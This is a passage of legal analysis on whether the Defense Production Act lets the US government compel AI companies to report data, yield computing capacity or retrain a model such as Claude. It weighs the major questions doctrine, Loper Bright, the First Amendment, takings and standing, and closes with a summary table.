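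Legal commentators disagree about what the ruling means for the major questions doctrine. May (2026), in *Modern Administrative Law 2026 Supplement*, describes the doctrine as "reinvigorated," whereas The Regulatory Review calls it "more tenuous." The vote supports the second view, since a majority of the Court did not apply the doctrine. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, thinks the decision could affect delegated powers well beyond trade but considers the doctrine's future far from settled.

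### Applying the doctrine to the three actions

The Defense Production Act's wording is better for the government than that of the emergency statute in the tariff case. In a part of the opinion that six justices joined, Roberts distinguished a 1976 case in which the Court had allowed fees on imported oil. The law in that case let the president take such action "as he deems necessary," and Roberts said the emergency statute lacked such "sweeping, discretion-conferring language." Section 101(a) of the Act has such language, since it lets the president prioritize contracts he "deems necessary or appropriate." However, those words concern when he may use a power and do not settle what it means to "allocate" something or to be "capable" of performing a contract.

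The reporting duty is the least likely of the three to count as a major question. Commerce estimated that it would take 5,000 hours of work a year, which comes to $2.5 million even at $500 an hour. The student loan program that the Court rejected in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) was worth $430 billion. Mehra argued in January 2025 that delays to AI products could make the cost significant, and that the 694 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2024 showed the issue's political importance. But section 4.2 of Biden's order did not make companies delay anything, and Commerce had used section 705 for mandatory surveys long before AI. Mehra also had to argue that the doctrine could apply to a president's own order, and three justices have since agreed with her on that point.

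A rated order for computing capacity is also fairly safe. If the Pentagon paid $3 an hour for each of 20,000 accelerators, it would spend about $526 million a year, which is a lot for one cloud contract but not unusual for the military. Congress expressly created the priority power, and agencies use it hundreds of thousands of times a year. An order rationing chips across the whole market would be more vulnerable because of its cost and because the government has not done anything similar for a long time. Still, section 101(b) expressly covers control of a civilian market and sets conditions for it, much as the tariff laws do for tariffs.

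An order to retrain a model has no such history. The government could argue that a single contract, worth at most a few hundred million dollars, is too small to raise a major question. But Roberts judged the tariffs by the full power Trump claimed, and here the government would be claiming the power to make any capable company redesign its product for national defense. Kagan might reach the same result without the major questions doctrine. The powers in Title I mainly concern who gets a product and when, so a power to order a redesign would be as out of place there as a tax was among the other 98 powers. The government's best answer would again be the Act's broad definition of "services."

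### Judges decide what the Act means

For forty years, courts generally deferred to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which requires judges to find the best reading themselves. They can still consider an agency's view, and Congress can still give officials discretion within limits that the courts enforce.

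A court would therefore not have to accept the Department of Homeland Security's view that the Act can compel a company to make something new, and Commerce could not settle the question by adopting that view in its regulations. *Trump's Pipeline Order to Test Limits of Cold War-Era Authority* (Bloomberg Government, March 2026) reported that lawyers quickly saw that *Loper Bright* was relevant to disputes under the Act.

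That pipeline belongs to Sable Offshore, an oil company that wanted to restart production off Santa Barbara. The onshore part of the system had been shut since it ruptured in 2015, and California regulators were blocking the restart. In December 2025 Sable asked the Energy Department for an order under the Defense Production Act requiring it to operate, so that it could override the state.

The department asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, whether such an order would work. The office's *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026) concluded on March 3 that it would. The office took a very broad view of the allocation power. It reasoned that a president who can allocate services can also make a company produce, because "services" includes effort needed for production. The definition also covers "development,"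 so a government lawyer could use the same argument for retraining.

After *Loper Bright*, a court would owe that reading no deference. The facts also make it a weaker precedent for AI. Sable already had the oil field and wanted to produce from it, so its lawyers were not asking the government to make it build a product it objected to. Energy production is also part of the Act's definition of national defense.

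### How far courts defer to a president's findings

Judges are more likely to defer on whether an order is necessary for national defense. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that they probably cannot review that finding at all under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law for challenging federal agencies. It relies on *Webster v. Doe* (1988), which concerned a law that let the director of the Central Intelligence Agency fire any employee whenever he "shall deem" it necessary or advisable. The Supreme Court held that those words left judges no standard for reviewing the decision, although an employee could still bring constitutional claims. Section 101(a) also uses the word "deem." A president's own orders are even harder to challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act because the president is not an agency.

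*Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, the 1996 case on which Mehra relies, points the other way. According to Mehra, the procurement law in that case also let the president act as he "shall deem necessary," but the court still reviewed President Clinton's order and struck it down. The two cases are compatible if "deem" protects a president's judgment about what the country needs but leaves judges to decide what the statute allows. On that view, a cloud company would probably lose if it argued that the Pentagon did not need 20,000 accelerators, but Anthropic could still argue that the Act does not cover retraining Claude.

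Courts also defer more to presidents when they act on foreign threats. Mehra cites *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), in which the Court upheld restrictions on entry by citizens of several countries. But that case concerned a power over foreigners at the border, and a court might look harder at an order telling an American company how to train its software. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) criticizes Judge Rita Lin for ruling in Anthropic's favor over its supply-chain designation, but still agrees that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review."

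Sable's case produced the most important recent ruling on the Act. Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued the order on March 13. In April a state judge, Donna Geck, still kept an earlier injunction against Sable in place, according to the Miami Herald. On August 19 a federal judge, Stephen Wilson, ruled that the order overrides any state law that conflicts with operating the onshore pipeline, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal judge allows Sable Offshore to continue California pipeline operations*. The blog Bud's Offshore Energy quotes Wilson as describing the Act as giving presidents "substantial discretionary power to compel private industry."

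If other courts follow Wilson, a valid federal order to keep an AI service running could override a state law restricting the service. The meat-plant cases had left that question open. But Goldberg (2026), in *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States*, expects the ruling to embolden federal officials but not to settle whether such orders are legal.

### Compelled reports and the First Amendment

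The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court set a lenient test for some business disclosures. The government can require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. Lower courts have also accepted other aims, such as public health.

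*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) shows the limits of that test. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post notices about state-funded abortions. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notices were not about the clinics' own services and abortion is a controversial subject.

The size of a computing cluster is a fact about the company's own business and hardly controversial. The result of a safety test is usually a fact too. The reporting duty is also less like the clinic notices because companies would report to officials in confidence, as they do with tax returns, and would not have to repeat a government message to their customers. But confidentiality is not a complete defense. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court struck down a California rule requiring charities to disclose their major donors to the state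 in confidence, because it could discourage people from joining or supporting a group.

Questions that ask for opinions are riskier than factual ones. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with the social media company X in its challenge to a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled topics such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges thought the law forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. "Did the model give accurate instructions for growing this pathogen?" has a factual answer, but Commerce's proposed catch-all question about national security concerns would make a company judge its own product, and the company might reasonably object.

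A rated order for computing capacity raises little First Amendment difficulty because it would apply to any customer, whatever the customer used the chips for. An AI developer that lost its chips might say that the government had interrupted its speech, but the government rationed newsprint during the Second World War even though newspapers had a much clearer claim to be speaking.

### Is training a model a form of speech?

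An order to retrain a model is harder to assess, because courts have not settled whether training or a model's answers count as speech. Rozenshtein sets out the case that they are protected: if training decisions are editorial choices, forcing Anthropic to remove safeguards against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance would make it express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that a social media platform can express itself through the posts it selects and removes. A developer could claim that it similarly expresses itself by deciding which requests its model will refuse.

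The opposing argument is that a model's answer may not be anyone's message, because the developer does not choose each sentence and often cannot predict it. In *Moody*, Justice Barrett questioned whether a platform that left its decisions to AI would still be expressing its own views. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, to treat a Character.AI chatbot's output as protected speech.

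The government could also cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Several law schools wanted to restrict military recruiters because they objected to the military's policy on gay service members. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that denied federal money to universities that did not give military recruiters the same access as other employers. The Court reasoned that the law regulated what the schools did rather than what they said, and that students would not mistake a recruiter's views for the school's. Similarly, few people would take a target list that Claude produced for the Pentagon as Anthropic's opinion about war.

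That comparison works better for some safeguards than others. If the military wanted a model to sort drone footage without refusing, it would mostly be asking for a working tool. If officials ordered a developer to make its model defend a government policy, the order would look much more like compelled speech. The government would probably have to show a compelling reason and that it had no less intrusive way to achieve its aim. That would be difficult if another company already sold a model that did what the military wanted.

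An order that removed contractual restrictions but left the model unchanged would raise a weaker speech claim, because it would change what a customer may do with the software. Even an order that the Act otherwise allowed could fail if the government issued it in retaliation for public criticism. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's supply-chain designation was retaliation of this kind.

### Who gets paid when an order displaces a customer?

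The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Physically taking goods almost always requires compensation. When a regulation only reduces the value of property, courts usually apply the *Penn Central* (1978) test, under which they consider the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action.

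A supplier that receives its normal price for a rated order has a weak claim under this clause. Just compensation generally means market value and usually excludes losses such as damaged relationships with other customers. The supplier would have a stronger claim if the government refused to pay the market price or made it sell on credit to a buyer that then defaulted. California's gas suppliers faced the risk of such a default in 2001.

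Customers who lose their place in the queue to a government order will usually get no compensation. In 1918 the government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output of steel plate for the year, and a company called Omnia lost a contract to buy some of it below the market price. The Supreme Court ruled in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) that Omnia was not entitled to compensation, because taking the steel had frustrated its contract but had not taken the contract itself. A startup that had booked general cloud capacity would be in much the same position.

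A customer that leased specific servers might have a stronger claim to compensation. *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931) concerned a paper mill with the right to draw water from a power company's canal at Niagara Falls. The government took the water to generate electricity during the First World War, and the Court awarded compensation because the mill had a property right in the water. A company that leased particular servers could similarly argue that the government had taken its right to use them, but one that only paid for hours of computing could not.

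The reporting duty raises a takings problem only if officials mishandle the information companies report. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property and found that the government could owe compensation for disclosing pesticide data after promising to keep it confidential. If Commerce published an AI company's training methods, the Act's confidentiality rule would help the company make a similar claim.

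Compensation for an order to retrain a model would be hard to calculate, because a product that its maker refuses to sell has no market price. A court might use the cost of the work or the sale price of a comparable model. Neither would address the company's main objection, that it does not want the product to exist. The Takings Clause usually provides money afterwards and leaves the order in place.

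Section 707, the Act's liability shield, does not require the government to pay anyone, including customers. It covers damages and penalties but does not mention injunctions, so a supplier facing one would have to argue that the federal order overrides state law. The Office of Legal Counsel reads the section broadly, and thought an order could displace penalties under a consent decree (a court-approved settlement), even one based on federal law. Wilson upheld Sable's order but still made the company pay $1.5 million for violating such a decree. If the violations came before the order, section 707 would not have covered them.

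The liability shield would be especially uncertain for a retrained model. If a developer removed safeguards on the Pentagon's orders, and a criminal stole the new version and used it to break into a hospital's computers, the developer would argue that the damage resulted "indirectly" from compliance. The hospital would answer that the order to supply a model to the military did not require the developer to store it carelessly.

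### How a company gets to court

The Act exempts its regulations from much of the Administrative Procedure Act but has its own public comment requirement. Since 2009, Title 50 of the U.S. Code has also required agencies to follow the ordinary rulemaking procedure when they write their general rules on priorities and allocations. A permanent reporting rule therefore normally needs public comment, but a rated order to one company does not, because it applies an existing rule.

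The exemption does not cover the Administrative Procedure Act's judicial review provisions. A company can still ask a court to set aside an agency's order, though it may face the argument that some findings are unreviewable.

Anyone who sues in federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A company that receives an order plainly has it. A customer that loses its chips because of an order to its supplier has a good claim too. *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025) allowed fuel producers to challenge emissions rules for cars, and May cites it as making it easier for businesses to challenge the regulation of other businesses. States can also sue when an order overrides their laws, as California did ten days after Wright's order to Sable, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Declaratory and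 Injunctive Relief* (2026). A member of the public who feared that a retrained model would be dangerous would find it much harder to establish standing, because the injury might never happen.

A company that challenges an order by refusing it risks criminal prosecution. It could argue that it did not act "willfully" because it sincerely believed the order was unlawful, but few executives would want to test that defense. Under *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), a company can often challenge a rule before the government enforces it if it would otherwise have to comply at great expense or risk serious penalties. The company could therefore obey the order while asking a judge to suspend it, as Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to do. It probably would not have to finish Commerce's appeals process first, because the order stays in force during the appeal.

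How quickly courts rule matters more for some orders than others. The Supreme Court struck down the tariffs about a year after Trump imposed the first of them, but the government can refund a tariff. Wilson took five months to rule on Sable. After that long, a cloud company could get its chips back, though it might have lost some customers, but Anthropic could not be sure of getting back every copy of a retrained model.

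### Why threats usually escape review

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a company can generally challenge an agency in court only after the agency takes a final action that changes the company's rights or obligations. A threat to issue an order is not such an action. If the company gives in and signs a new contract, a court still has no order to review, and customers who lose out may never learn why.

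The main exception is for threats against speech. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to sue a New York official for allegedly pressuring insurers to cut ties with it because of its advocacy. An AI company could bring a similar claim if officials threatened to use the Act unless it stopped criticizing them. The exception applies less well to a demand for different contract terms, because the government can say it was simply negotiating for a product.

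The table rates the government's legal position on each action. The last row concerns its chances of keeping a challenge out of court.

| Doctrine | Reporting duty | Rated order for computing capacity | Order to retrain a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major questions | Strong: low cost and a long history of mandatory surveys | Strong: Congress expressly created the power and agencies use it constantly | Weak: no precedent or clear wording, though a majority of justices might not apply the doctrine |
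| Meaning of the Act after *Loper Bright* | Contested: cluster data fits a study of industry better than weapons tests do | Strong: the Act plainly covers priority for a service the company sells | Contested: "capable" and "services" help the government, but judges owe its reading no deference |
| First Amendment | Strong for facts, contested for opinions about risk | Strong: the order regulates ordinary commerce | Contested: courts have not settled whether training is speech |
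| Takings | Strong, if officials keep trade secrets confidential | Strong: the supplier gets paid, and most customers lose only a contract | Contested: the product has no market price, but a claim for money would rarely stop the order |
| Avoiding judicial review | Weak: a company can challenge the rule before anyone enforces it | Contested: judges may not review the need for the order, but can decide whether the Act allows it | Weak once officials issue an order, strong while they only threaten one |
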